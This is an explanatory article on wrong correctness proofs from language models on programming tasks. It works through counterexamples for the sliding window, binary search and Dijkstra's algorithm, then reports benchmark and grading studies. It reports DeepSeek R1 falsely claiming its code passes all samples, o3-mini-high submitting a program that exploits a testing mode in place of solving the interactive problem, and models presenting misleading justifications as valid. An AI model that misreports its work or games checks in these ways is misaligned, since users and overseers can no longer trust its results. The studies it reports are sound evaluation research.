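# Wrong correctness proofs from language models on programming tasks

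## What a correctness proof must show, and how it uses the task's conditions

When a large language model writes a program, it usually adds some explanation of why the program works. This explanation, or *rationale*, can be anything from one closing sentence to several pages of mathematics. The most ambitious kind is a *correctness proof*, an argument that the program gives the right output on every input the task allows. A rationale can read well and still be wrong. In particular, it can leave out a fact about the input that the method depends on, such as "all numbers are positive" or "the list is sorted". Readers need a few ideas from the theory of algorithms to see why that omission matters and how to spot it.

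### Tasks, constraints and counterexamples

Programming contest tasks make convenient examples because they all have the same parts. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts for judges of the ICPC, a team contest for university students. A task opens with a statement, usually written as a story. It then gives the input format, the range of every input value, and one or more *samples*, which are small inputs printed with their correct outputs. The judges also prepare secret tests, and a program must give the right output on all of them within a time limit.

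A program can pass all the tests and still be incorrect. Verhoeff and colleagues write that they are interested in formally correct programs but that judging relies on testing. ICPC's *INFORMATION FOR CONTESTANTS (for working with the contest site Kattis)* similarly defines an accepted program as one that solved the problem "as far as Kattis could tell", where Kattis is the website that runs the tests.

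A *constraint*, or condition, is a fact about the input that the task guarantees. (Formal verification calls this a precondition.) Judges must write a separate program to check that their tests obey the constraints, and contestants can rely on them. For example, ICPC tells teams that if a statement specifies that an integer is positive, they need not check for or handle anything else. A program is correct if it gives the right output on every input within the constraints. A *counterexample* is an input within the constraints on which the program gives a wrong output, and one is enough to show that the program is incorrect. An input that breaks the constraints doesn't count as a counterexample.

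The choice of method depends on the task's constraints because fast methods tend to rely on them. After a contest, the judges often publish an *editorial*, a plain-language account of the intended algorithm and why it works. Verhoeff and colleagues reprint one for a task called Geometry Rush, in which a player steers between a jagged floor and a jagged ceiling. The editorial's solution starts from the fact that successive corners of the floor and ceiling never move back to the left, and uses this to justify sweeping across the field once with two pointers.

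### The sliding window, traced

A simple example is the task of finding the length of the shortest run of consecutive numbers in a list whose sum is at least a target K. In NeetCode's *209. Minimum Size Subarray Sum*, the list holds up to 100,000 numbers, each between 1 and 10,000, and K is at least 1. Trying every run would work, but a list of 100,000 numbers contains about five billion runs.

The standard fast method is the *sliding window*. It keeps a left end and a right end and the sum of everything between them:

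```
left = 1, sum = 0, best = infinity
for right = 1 to n:
    sum = sum + a[right]
    while sum >= K:
        best = min(best, right - left + 1)
        sum = sum - a[left]
        left = left + 1
```

Each end of the window only moves right, so 100,000 numbers take at most 200,000 moves. In NeetCode's first sample, [2, 1, 5, 1, 5, 3] with K = 10, the sum rises through 2, 3, 8 and 9 to 14, when the window holds five numbers. The program records a length of 5, drops the 2 (sum 12, length 4), drops the 1 (sum 11, length 3) and drops the first 5, which leaves a sum of 6. The last number brings the sum to 9, which is less than 10. The answer is 3, for the run 5, 1, 5.

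To show that a loop works on every allowed list, a proof usually relies on an *invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. According to the University of Toronto's lecture notes on such proofs, the proof must show that the invariant holds at the start if the precondition does, that each round preserves it, and that the loop ends and the invariant then implies the required result. For the sliding window, a suitable invariant is that, after each round, `best` is the length of the shortest qualifying run that ends at or before the current right end.

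The first part holds because at the start there are no runs yet and `best` is infinity. For the middle part, every length the program records belongs to a real run with sum at least K, so `best` can't be too small. It could still be too large if the program missed a shorter run. Suppose the run from position i to position r has a sum of at least K. We then consider where the left end, l, is when the program has finished with r.

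If i lies to the left of l, the program has already dropped the number at i. It drops a number only after recording the window that starts there, and that window ended at r or earlier, so the program has recorded a window at least as short as the run from i to r. If i is l or lies to its right, the run sits inside the window from l to r, whose sum is below K because the inner loop has stopped. The proof must still show that *if the window from l to r sums to less than K, so does every shorter window ending at r*. Given that step, the run from i to r cannot reach K, so the program has not missed a qualifying run.

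The step holds because dropping numbers from the left cannot raise the sum, which is true only if no number is negative. *Two Pointers* (Dhiman, 2021) solves a related task using the same observation, that for positive integers every part of an interval with a small sum also has a small sum. The rest of the proof does not depend on the signs of the numbers. It does use the other constraint, K ≥ 1, though this is easy to overlook. An empty window has sum 0, which is below K, so the inner loop cannot run past the right end.

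Now allow negative numbers and run the program on [5, −4, 3, 4] with K = 7.

| Step | Window | Sum | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 5 | 5 | 5 | below 7, moves on |
| add −4 | 5, −4 | 1 | below 7, moves on |
| add 3 | 5, −4, 3 | 4 | below 7, moves on |
| add 4 | 5, −4, 3, 4 | 8 | reaches 7, records length 4 |
| drop 5 | −4, 3, 4 | 3 | below 7, stops |

The program answers 4, but the right answer is 2, since 3 + 4 = 7. The last row shows the step failing, because the window −4, 3, 4 sums to less than K while the shorter window 3, 4 does not. A tutorial titled *862. Shortest Subarray with Sum at Least K* (2026) gives the same explanation, that removing elements from the left might not decrease the sum.

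The version with negative numbers is also a standard exercise, and its wording barely differs from the first. In *0862. Shortest Subarray With Sum at Least K*, the task is to find the shortest run with sum at least K. The prose doesn't mention signs, but a single line in the limits allows values from −100,000 to 100,000. The plain sliding window gets all three samples right, even though one contains a negative number: [1] with K = 1, [1, 2] with K = 4, and [2, −1, 2] with K = 3. A programmer who posts as aakarshmadhavan on the contest site Codeforces ran into a harder case, [84, −37, 32, 40, 95] with K = 167, for which the method returns 5 instead of the correct answer, 3.

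### Binary search, greedy choices and Dijkstra's algorithm

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. In the unsorted list [3, 1, 2], a search for 3 first checks 1, which is less than 3, so it discards 1 and everything to its left. Only 2 remains, so the search reports that 3 is absent, even though 3 is the first element. The proof of binary search needs the step "if the middle element is too small, so is everything before it", which is justified only because the list is sorted.

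The sliding window and the binary-search method both depend on the list having no negative numbers. AlgoMaster's *Minimum Size Subarray Sum* solves the positive version of the window task by computing the list's running totals and, for each starting point, using binary search to find the first total that is large enough. Binary search needs a sorted list, and the totals are sorted only because no number is negative, so a proof of this method uses that condition to show that the totals never decrease. On [5, −4, 3, 4] with K = 7, the binary-search version returns the correct answer, 2, but the sliding window does not. On [5, −4, 0, 0] with K = 5, the sliding window is correct, but the binary-search version finds no run, even though the 5 alone is enough. A counterexample to one algorithm may therefore fail to expose another that wrongly relies on the same condition.

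A *greedy algorithm* makes the best-looking choice at each step and never revises it. For example, to fit as many meetings as possible into one room, a greedy rule can accept the meeting that ends earliest, remove those that clash with it, and repeat. The usual way to prove such a rule correct is an *exchange argument* (Chekuri and Hulett, 2025), which considers any other solution, finds the first choice where it differs from the greedy one, and shows that swapping in the greedy choice does not make it worse. Here the greedy meeting ends no later than the one it replaces, so it fits in the same slot without clashing with any later meeting. Repeating the swap turns any best timetable into the greedy one without reducing the number of meetings.

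The words "at no loss" in this proof depend on the condition that every meeting counts equally. If a meeting from nine to ten is worth 1 and one from nine to twelve is worth 5, the greedy rule picks the first and gets 1 instead of 5. Chekuri and Hulett warn that wrong greedy rules are very easy to invent, and their course accepts no greedy algorithm without a formal proof. The same requirement applies when a language model chooses a greedy method. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming* (2026) describes greedy code as resting on an implicit correctness proof, typically an exchange argument.

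Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, is greedy too. It keeps the best distance found so far to each point, repeatedly picks the unfinished point with the smallest distance, marks that distance as final and uses it to improve the distances to the point's neighbours. It gives a wrong answer on a network with three one-way roads: A→B with weight 2, A→C with weight 3, and C→B with weight −2. Starting from A, the algorithm records B at 2 and C at 3, then makes B final. The true distance to B is 3 − 2 = 1, through C, but B is already final when the algorithm processes C. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that once a point has left the queue, the algorithm never considers another path to it. Theorem of the Day, a mathematics website, prints a counterexample with the same recorded and true distances.

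The proof in Stanford's *Dijkstra and Bellman-Ford* (2025), a set of lecture notes, makes it possible to point at the broken line. It considers the point x that the algorithm is about to settle and the last point z on a true shortest path to x whose recorded distance is already correct. Since the rest of the path has non-negative weight, the proof says, the distance to z is at most the distance to x. In the example x is B and z is C, and the inequality would read 3 ≤ 1. (Stanford's pseudocode does let a late discovery overwrite a settled distance, so on this network it would end with the correct 1 for B. Add a road B→D with cost 5 and the luck runs out: D stays at 7 when its true distance is 6.)

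### When a proof has to use a condition

All of these failures have the same logical form, which gives readers a way to test a rationale without running anything. *If a claim is false without condition C, then every valid proof of the claim uses C.* A valid proof that never used C would still work if C were deleted from the task, so it would also prove the claim for inputs that violate C. But the claim is false for at least one of those inputs. An argument that never uses C, not even through a lemma, therefore has a gap that can be closed only by using C, and even that may not be enough. Kuperberg, in *How not to prove theorems in mathematics*, describes the same reasoning from the side of the proof's author, who learns from a counterexample that a gap will never be filled.

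The test can be applied to this plausible rationale for the sliding window: "Whenever the sum reaches K, we shrink the window as far as possible, so we always record the shortest valid window ending at each position. Each element enters and leaves the window at most once, so the algorithm is correct and runs in linear time." It reads smoothly but never mentions the sign of the elements. The program fails on [5, −4, 3, 4], so the rationale must have a gap, and knowing this makes the gap much easier to find. "As far as possible" means until the sum first drops below K, and the argument gives no reason why shrinking further could not bring the sum back up. It is true that each element enters and leaves the window at most once, but this bears only on speed. Much of the first sentence just describes what the loop does, which is close to what Kuperberg calls proof by describing the conclusion,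 an account of how things would work if the claim were true.

A sound proof can use a condition through a lemma, without naming it at the critical line. For example, a step can rely on the running totals being in increasing order if the proof has shown this earlier. A proof can also cite a known theorem, but the theorem's own conditions must hold. "By the correctness of Dijkstra's algorithm" is a complete step only if the task guarantees non-negative edge weights and the proof relies on that guarantee somewhere.

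The test also assumes that C is decisive, meaning that the solution is wrong without it. This has to be shown with a counterexample, because a task can list constraints that its solution doesn't need. LibreTexts' *How to write a proof* tells students that they will probably, though not certainly, need each hypothesis explicitly. Sometimes a proof can leave one out harmlessly. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Kyle Miller recalls moving a long proof by cases to a new version of Lean, a proof-checking language, and getting a warning about an unused assumption. The proof had never used the fact that it was in any particular case, and half of it could be removed. The window task is a milder example. The task requires positive numbers, but the proof also works with zeros and only needs the numbers to be non-negative. A rationale that relies on "non-negative" has therefore used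 as much of the constraint as it needs.

A proof can use a condition that the claim doesn't depend on. The Stanford notes explain that Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't work with negative weights by pointing out that the proof used non-negativity a few times. That is a good hint about where to look, but another proof might not need the condition. Ruling that out takes a counterexample, which the three-road network provides.

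Mathematics teachers have long asked students to check for unused conditions. Polya's checklist in *How to Solve It* includes "Did you use the whole condition?", and reviewers using a Michigan Tech form for proofs check whether the writer stated explicitly where each hypothesis is used.

A proof can pass this test by using C, or at least mentioning it, and still be wrong. The simplest way is to cite the condition for a step that doesn't settle correctness. For example, "since all numbers are positive, the sum grows as the window expands" is true, but it concerns the right end of the window, and the proof depends on what happens at the left. The University of Washington notes contain a more instructive case. Students keep proposing to handle negative costs in Dijkstra's algorithm by adding a constant to every edge so that none is negative, and then running the algorithm. An argument for this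 repair would name the decisive condition, make sure it holds, and apply a correct theorem, but it would still be wrong.

The repair, adding 3 to every edge, works on the notes' first network. The first route costs 2 + 3 = 5 and the second costs 7 − 3 = 4. After the repair they cost 11 and 10, so the second is still cheaper. But if the edge of cost 7 is split into edges of cost 2 and 5, the second route has three edges and gains 9, while the first gains only 6. The second route then costs 13 and the first 11, so the algorithm wrongly picks the first. The altered network meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem gives the shortest path in that network, but the task asks for the shortest path in the original. A reader who only scanned the argument for the words "non-negative weights" would have accepted it.

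### Three questions about one answer

When a model returns a program with a rationale, three questions need separate answers: is the code right, is the rationale right, and did the model take the task's conditions into account when it produced the code?

Correct code can come with a flawed proof. For example, a sliding-window solution to the version with positive numbers is correct, but if it is justified by the flawed rationale above, its proof has a gap. A proof can also be sound while the code makes a mistake in implementing the method it proves. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of contest programming by models, keeps the two judgements separate. One of its case studies lists the annotators' verdict on each model's algorithm beside the result of running its program.

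Some published tutorials also pair a working program with a false explanation. To handle negative numbers in the window task, one can keep a queue of candidate starting points, each with the running total just before it. When a new starting point has a total no larger than an older one's, the older one can be dropped, because a run from the new point to the same endpoint is shorter and its sum is at least as large. *862. Shortest Subarray with Sum at Least K* correctly describes dropping candidates from the back of the queue if their totals are larger. But its "key insight" is that an earlier start with a smaller or equal total is always better, which is backwards. In [1, 5] with K = 5, the earlier start has the smaller total and yields a run of length 2, while the later start yields a run of length 1, the 5 by itself.

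The third question is whether the task's constraint affected the model's choice of method. Sliding-window solutions are common in public code and tutorials, and so is the phrase "since all numbers are positive". A model could produce both by repeating a common pattern, even if the constraint made no difference to its choice. The constraint could also have decided the choice without being mentioned in the explanation. People use *faithful* in two senses. An explanation may match what the code does, or it may match what led the model to write that code. A rationale for the sliding window can be a valid proof and faithful in the first sense without being faithful in the second.

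## A documented case: DeepSeek R1's wrong argument for a greedy algorithm

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes two models' attempts at the same contest task. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, ends with a wrong program based on a greedy rule and a short explanation of why it should work. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, released in April 2025, tries the same rule but drops it after finding an input on which it fails. Both models are far behind current ones, but understanding R1's error takes no advanced mathematics, and a reader can check every step by hand.

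### The task and its solution

The task is problem 2046B on Codeforces. Its difficulty rating of 1600 puts it in the benchmark's easy tier. The input is a list of up to 100,000 positive whole numbers. A move adds 1 to any one number and sends it to the back of the list. In the example in Luogu's *CF2046B Move Back at a Cost*, moving the 5 in [3, 5, 1, 9] produces [3, 1, 9, 6]. The goal is to make the list as small as possible in *lexicographic order*, using any number of moves. Of two lists of the same length, the smaller one has the smaller number at the first position where they differ.

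In the finished list, the numbers that never moved come first, in their original order, followed by the moved numbers in the order of their last moves. The player can choose the order of the moves, so one move per number is enough to put the moved numbers in any order, and a second move would only add another 1. Each moved number should therefore move once, smallest first. The difficult part is deciding which numbers to move.

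The official tutorial, which Zheng and colleagues reprint, builds the answer from left to right. The answer must begin with the smallest number in the list, so everything before that number moves to the back, and each moved number increases by 1. The next place goes to either the smallest number remaining to the right or the smallest moved number, including its added 1. As long as no moved number is strictly smaller, the number on the right stays, and any unsettled numbers before it move to the back. Once a moved number is strictly smaller, all the remaining unsettled numbers move too, and all the moved numbers follow in increasing order.

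On [5, 2, 1, 4], the 1 comes first, so 5 and 2 move and become 6 and 3. The next candidate on the right is 4, but the pile contains a 3, so the 4 also moves and becomes 5. The result is [1, 3, 5, 6], which a player can reach by moving the 2, then the 4, then the 5.

### R1's rule and the gap in its argument

R1 recognised early on that the task called for a greedy method, and then spent most of the transcript on variations of one idea. Its final program does the following:

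```
kept = [], moved = []
for each number x, from left to right:
    if some number to the right of x is smaller than x:
        add x + 1 to moved
    else:
        add x to kept
sort moved
answer = kept, followed by moved
```

The rule agrees with the official solution on three of the four numbers in [5, 2, 1, 4]:

| Number | Is a smaller number to its right? | R1's rule | Best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
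| 5 | yes | moves, becomes 6 | moves, becomes 6 |
| 2 | yes | moves, becomes 3 | moves, becomes 3 |
| 1 | no | stays | stays |
| 4 | no | stays | moves, becomes 5 |
| Result | | [1, 4, 3, 6] | [1, 3, 5, 6] |

R1's explanation restates the program in four steps and then gives one sentence of justification. According to that sentence, the method works because the moved elements all go to the end in sorted order, "which is lex smallest". Sorted order is best *for a given set of moved numbers*, because swapping two neighbouring moved numbers that are out of order makes the list lexicographically smaller. But the explanation gives no reason to think that R1 moved the right numbers.

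To fill the gap, R1 would have had to show that every number with a smaller one to its right must move, and that every other number should stay. A short exchange argument proves the first part. Suppose a solution keeps x although a smaller number y is further right. Keeping y instead, and moving x and everything between them, puts y in x's place and changes nothing before it, so the new list is smaller.

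The part about staying is false, and the 4 in [5, 2, 1, 4] is a counterexample. Nothing to its right is smaller, but the 2 becomes a 3 when it is moved, and a 3 in second place gives a smaller list than a 4 does. An attempt to write out an exchange argument for this part would have failed, because putting the 4 back in second place makes the list larger.

R1's explanation never compares a kept number with a moved one. Its rule gives the best list exactly when no kept number is greater than the smallest moved number (counting the extra 1), and the task doesn't guarantee that. Zheng and colleagues describe the omission as a missing condition for when to stop the greedy selection. A small fix is to also move, after the loop, every kept number greater than the smallest number in `moved`. On [5, 2, 1, 4], the smallest moved number is 3, so the fixed program also moves the 4 and gives the right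 answer.

### The claim about the samples

R1 also wrote that its code "passes all the samples". Tracing the program by hand on the three samples from the Codeforces problem page shows that this is false. The last column of this table traces a slower procedure that R1 wrote earlier in the transcript.

| Sample | Correct answer | R1's final program | R1's earlier procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 1 3 | 1 3 3 | 1 3 3 | 1 3 3 |
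| 1 2 2 1 4 | 1 1 3 3 5 | **1 1 4 3 3** | 1 1 3 3 5 |
| 1 2 3 6 5 4 | 1 2 3 4 6 7 | 1 2 3 4 6 7 | **1 2 3 4 6 8** |

The final program fails the second sample for the same reason as before. It keeps the 4 although both moved 2s have become 3s. In the other two samples, no kept number is greater than the smallest moved one, so the missing comparison makes no difference.

Nothing in the transcript suggests that R1 ran the program. Before giving the program, R1 wrote that it would produce code that passes all the samples "and hope it works", and its later claim may only repeat that intention. R1 also had trouble with the second sample. It guessed that the numbers in positions 2, 3 and 4 had moved to the end, then broke off with "but how?". In fact the two 2s and the final 4 have to move, but R1's final rule leaves that 4 in place.

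The earlier procedure holds all the numbers in a queue, including those it has already moved. If the front number is the smallest in the queue, it goes into the answer. Otherwise it gains 1 and goes to the back. This compares the 4 with the moved 3s, so the procedure gets the second sample right. It gets the third wrong because it sends the 6 to the back twice. The objection in R1's output was the procedure's speed, since it could take about n² steps on a list of n numbers. The final program is fast enough, but it no longer uses the moved numbers to decide what to keep. Zheng and colleagues cut the attempts between the two, so readers can't see how the comparison was dropped.

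### How o4-mini-high found the counterexample

o4-mini-high could run code. It wrote a brute-force program that tries every sequence of up to n moves on a short list, and compared its guesses with the results. Its first guess was to keep everything from some position onwards and move everything before it. That fails on [1, 2, 1], for example, where the best result is [1, 1, 3].

The next guess goes through the numbers from smallest to largest and keeps each one that is to the right of all those already kept. The code looks quite different from R1's, but it keeps the same numbers, because a number qualifies only if nothing smaller is to its right. This guess succeeded on the lists where the first one had failed. o4-mini-high then tried random lists of four numbers between 1 and 5, and the guess failed on [5, 2, 1, 4], returning [1, 4, 3, 6] as R1's program does.

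The earlier tests used only numbers from 1 to 3, so they could not have shown that the rule was wrong. In such a list, a moved number starts at 2 or more and becomes at least 3, so it can't be smaller than a kept number. Once a 4 is allowed, the rule can fail on a list of just three numbers. For [2, 1, 4], R1's program gives [1, 4, 3], while the best result is [1, 3, 5]. This input differs from the first official sample only in its last number.

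o4-mini-high then added the missing comparison, but got the case of equality wrong. Another random test turned up [4, 1, 1, 5], where the revised rule moved the 5 and gave [1, 1, 5, 6] instead of [1, 1, 5, 5]. When a kept number equals the smallest moved one, it should stay. With that change o4-mini-high had a correct solution.

However, the published log contains no proof of it. Each correction followed a failed test, and some of the comments in between are no clearer than R1's. One passage about choosing between candidate values concludes, "It's all a balance!" o4-mini-high did better than R1 by testing its rule, and the log doesn't show that it found a better argument.

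### How much one pair of transcripts can establish

The R1 transcript shows that a model can end a long attempt with a fluent, partly true justification that skips the step on which correctness depends. Anyone can confirm this with a list of four numbers, whereas most one-line verdicts don't give readers enough to check. In *Idea First, Code Later*, for example, an annotator says one editorial is wrong because the model counts from the root of a tree to a node but not from the node to the leaves. The model seems to have made a similar error, handling one half of the problem and omitting the other, but a reader can't check this without the editorial.

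A single case can't show how often such errors occur. Zheng and colleagues also selected the problem, cut the parts of R1's working that they found repetitive, and added their own comments. They mention that o4-mini-high's log is curated too, so its lack of unproductive repetition is weak evidence about how the model worked.

The contrast between the models is also hard to interpret because o4-mini-high had tools and R1's transcript shows none. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the tools may have helped o4-mini-high explore strategies better and spot the crucial observations more accurately. Testing whether the tools explain the difference would take a run of o4-mini-high without a terminal, or of R1 with one. R1's justification comes after its code, so R1 could have made it up at the end, and it doesn't show why R1 settled on the rule.

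### Answers that break a positivity condition

R1 overlooked a comparison that the task leaves implicit, but models also overlook conditions that a task states explicitly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Algorithm*, tested five Qwen3 models from 2025 on contest problems. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, compare the wrong programs with accepted ones and sort the errors into thirteen types. One type is solutions that satisfy the main equation but break another requirement, such as that a value be positive, non-zero or within a range. Examples include constructions that satisfy b ⊕ c = a but produce a 0 or a number out of range, and a failure to treat powers of two separately.

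The symbol ⊕ (XOR) compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. Suppose a task asks for two positive numbers b and c with b ⊕ c = a. A natural construction takes the leading binary digit of a as b and the rest as c. For a = 6, which is 110 in binary, this gives 4 and 2. A model could justify it by arguing that the two parts share no digits, so their XOR must be a. That argument is valid for every a. But for a = 8 the construction gives 8 and 0, and 0 isn't positive. (If the range allows it, 9 and 1 would work.)

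The XOR task requires the output to be positive, so a proof must establish positivity, whereas a sliding-window proof can use it as a given fact about the input. A rationale that proves only the equation is therefore incomplete, even if every line of it is true.

GPT-5.2 put 20 failures (2.66%) in this category. It put 11 (1.46%) under invalid assumptions of monotonicity, such as using a sliding window on a list with negative numbers, and 19 (2.53%) under greedy choices with no global invariant. The largest category, with 214 failures (28.46%), was choosing the wrong abstract problem. The boundaries between categories are loose. In one analysis that Xu and colleagues print, GPT-5.2 first identifies a wrong choice of variables and equations but then classifies the failure as misreading the problem statement. The counts are also based on wrong programs, so they don't show how the accompanying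 rationales dealt with the neglected conditions.

Xu and colleagues turned the categories into a checklist for the model that reviews the code, but the checklist didn't always lead to a correction. Giving the reviewer a report on each problem's pitfalls was more useful and raised the share of problems that Qwen3-Coder-30B solved from 38.87% to 48.27%. Those reports drew on an earlier analysis of the failures, which a model facing a new problem wouldn't have.

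### A distance formula with missing absolute values

One complete run in the same study includes the argument, the code and a counterexample. Xu and colleagues don't say which of their models produced it. In the task, players L and R start at the same point, and each picks a velocity from a list of up to 100,000. The program must find the greatest possible *Manhattan distance* between them after one second. This distance, |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|, is how far a person would walk between two points on a grid of streets.

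Checking every pair of velocities would take too long, but there is a useful identity:

|x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂| = max( |(x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂)|, |(x₁ − y₁) − (x₂ − y₂)| )

The identity lets a program look only at the largest and smallest values of x + y and x − y for each player. In its plan, the model left out the absolute values on the right-hand side, reasoning that the difference between two sums is greatest when one is as large as possible and the other as small as possible. Like R1's remark about sorting, this is true but supports a different step. It explains how to maximise the formula but does not show that the formula gives the distance. Without the absolute values, the right-hand side equals (x₁ − x₂) + |y₁ − y₂|, which is the Manhattan distance only if x₁ − x₂ is not negative, and the task does not guarantee that.

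The program gets the sample wrong. L can choose velocity (1, 3) or (−3, 2), and R can choose (2, 1) or (4, 2). The program computes 4 − 3 = 1 from the sums and −2 − 1 = −3 from the differences, so it prints 1. The correct answer is 7, from L's (−3, 2) and R's (4, 2), where x₁ − x₂ is −7. If those were the only two velocities, the program would print −7, which can't be a distance.

Given the failed sample, the reviewing model made many false starts before finding that the program also needed to subtract L's smallest values from R's largest. On that sample, the revised program takes the maximum of 1, −3, 7 and 7. It is correct on every input because the four differences cover both possible signs of each expression in the identity.

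The argument remained wrong. In its second review, the model repeated the formula without absolute values, rejected it, returned to it, and finally called both the reasoning and the code correct. The workflow did little to prompt a correction, because only the code goes back for revision when the reviewer asks for a "fix", and the plan changes only if the reviewer asks for a "rethink". The argument still contained the false identity when the program passed and the process ended.

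## How often experts find the reasoning wrong

A rationale can be right or wrong, and so can the program it comes with, so every answer falls into one of four groups:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rationale right** | A sound argument for a working program | A sound method with a faulty or slow implementation |
| **Rationale wrong** | A working program whose argument has a gap or a false step | Usually, a program that carries out a wrong idea |

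Most published figures are pass rates, which give the column totals of this table but not the individual cells. If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, 70 answers belong in the left column and 30 in the right, but the number of wrong rationales could be anything from 0 to 100. Someone has to read the answers to find that number. *Idea First, Code Later* found that very few people can do this well, typically contestants who have reached the ICPC World Finals, and that the work can take hours.

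Three groups of researchers had experts read the reasoning, and each covered a different part of the table. Zheng and colleagues sorted failed programs by cause, so their results cover only the right column. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) reports grades for written proofs that came without programs. The grades show how many proofs had faults, but not whether code based on them would have worked. The 22 editorials in *Idea First, Code Later* have both an expert's verdict and a test result, so they fill all four cells, though with small numbers.

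### Failed programs by o3-mini and by people

LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, held 584 contest problems by late April 2025. With one attempt per problem and no tools, o4-mini-high, the best model they tested, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. DeepSeek R1 solved 56.3%, 9.9% and 0%, respectively.

To find out why programs fail, a team of olympiad medallists examined 125 rejected submissions by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, and 125 by people with a similar contest rating. For each, they recorded the judge's verdict, decided whether the idea or the implementation was at fault, and noted whether the program failed even on the sample tests.

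o3-mini made 34 more errors of algorithmic logic than the people did, and 25 fewer errors in implementing the logic. Every mistake in setting initial values or formatting input and output was a human one. Since each group had 125 submissions, a surplus of 34 means that faulty algorithmic logic accounts for at least 27% of o3-mini's failures. It doesn't tell us how often o3-mini reasons badly overall, because the annotators looked only at programs that had failed.

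o3-mini also had 45 more programs that failed on the samples, so at least 36% of its failures came with a counterexample printed in the task itself. But o3-mini had no way to run its code, whereas people can try the samples before they submit. Zheng and colleagues expect models with a terminal to make far fewer of these mistakes.

In their abstract, they also write that models often produce "confidently incorrect justifications". Their analysis of the failures gives no rate for this, and the labels can't supply one, because the prompt asked only for a C++ program and the annotators labelled the cause of each failure rather than the quality of any argument. The labels do identify wrong algorithms, though, and since a wrong algorithm has no valid correctness proof, any proof o3-mini gave for one would have contained an error.

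The benchmark results also hint that models sometimes write working programs without a sound argument. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-medium ten attempts at each problem instead of one, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. Game theory, greedy algorithms and case work were among the five categories that improved most, and the researchers note that contestants can often solve such problems by guessing a conclusion. A program based on a correct guess passes the tests even if the model has no argument for it. Nobody graded the reasoning behind the accepted programs, so it is unknown how often this happens.

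Zheng and colleagues print one unusual wrong justification. It concerns an *interactive* problem, in which a program has to uncover hidden information by sending queries to the judges' program. The problem, from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship, hides an expression such as ((x−x)−x). o3-mini-high wrote a program that sends no queries. If the input already contains the hidden expression, the program prints it. Otherwise it prints a fixed expression of the right length. The accompanying explanation describes the code accurately, including that the second branch is a fallback, but presents the program as an acceptable way to pass. The argument relies on a special testing mode in which the input includes the answer. In the real contest the input doesn't include it, so the argument fails there.

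### Proofs that graders marked without knowing the author

Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, on the two take-home exams of a third-year algorithm theory course at ETH Zurich. Each exam had four exercises, and students had two weeks to design algorithms, prove them correct and analyse their running time. A member of the teaching team who did no grading added the models' solutions to the 134 student submissions for the first exam and the 122 for the second. The graders learned of the experiment only afterwards.

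| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| First exam (pass mark 50%) | 46% | 62% |
| Second exam (pass mark 60%) | 56% | 92% |
| Exercises with unjustified claims | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Exercises with misleading claims | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Exercises with mathematical errors | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams. o1-preview passed both and did better than 36% of the students on the first and 58% on the second.

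An *unjustified claim* here is a plausible argument without enough support, and a *misleading claim* is an invalid argument that the answer presents as valid. Mathematical errors include slips in algebra, missed edge cases and misapplied theorems. A proof that omits a decisive condition could fall into any of these categories. The sliding-window rationale that never mentions signs would be an unjustified claim. If the task allowed negative numbers and the rationale stated that shrinking the window always lowers the sum, it would be a misleading claim. Citing Dijkstra's theorem for a network with negative weights would be a mathematical error. The counts therefore can't show how often a missing condition caused the problem. They are also counts of exercises, so an answer with one gap counts the same as an answer with ten.

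Across the three rows, graders found something wrong in all eight of GPT-4o's answers and in six of o1-preview's. They deducted few or no marks for some of these faults. The grading schemes didn't always penalise unjustified claims, and graders sometimes just left a comment. On the second exam, o1-preview scored 92% even though two of its four answers contained unjustified claims. One of those two, on ranking web pages, received nearly full marks.

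On an exercise about random search trees, for example, GPT-4o gave a complicated recursive formula without deriving it, while o1-preview reached the correct result and showed the derivation. On an exercise about locating points in the plane, both models took the same wrong approach and did badly. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models lacked either the course material or the spatial intuition the problem requires.

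The graders said misleading claims were a major difficulty. To reject one, they had to disprove an argument that looked sound, which took longer than checking a correct solution. All but one grader said they couldn't tell the models' answers from the students', even after learning which were which.

Ding and colleagues gave the models an advantage by generating three answers to each exercise and submitting the best. They also removed repeated problem statements, surplus headings and stretches of thinking aloud, mainly so that the format wouldn't reveal which answers came from models. On the other hand, the models saw the lecture notes only where an exercise required a particular result, and some students may have used AI themselves. The result of 7 against 3 is good evidence that o1-preview justified its claims better than GPT-4o, but eight exercises, with one submitted answer per model for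 each, are too few to give a precise rate for either.

Memory may explain part of o1-preview's success. For one exercise, the instructors had disguised a known problem about logical formulas as a question about electrical circuits, and o1-preview still identified the structure and solved it well. Ding and colleagues then tried an exercise from an earlier year for which they could find no solution online. Both the book it came from and the book's list of corrections had stated it incorrectly. On one part, o1-preview's answer looked well reasoned at first glance, but its correct-looking fragments didn't form an explanation. The researchers present this as support for a hypothesis, and a single exercise can't show more than that.

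### Twenty-two editorials and the programs that followed

*Idea First, Code Later* includes an expert review of editorials for 11 problems from a 2025 midterm contest at the National University of Singapore. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 each wrote an editorial for every problem and then a program based on it. A medallist of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, judged the editorials without knowing which model had written them.

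| Editorial | Program | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Right | Failed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Failed | 5 | 2 | 7 |

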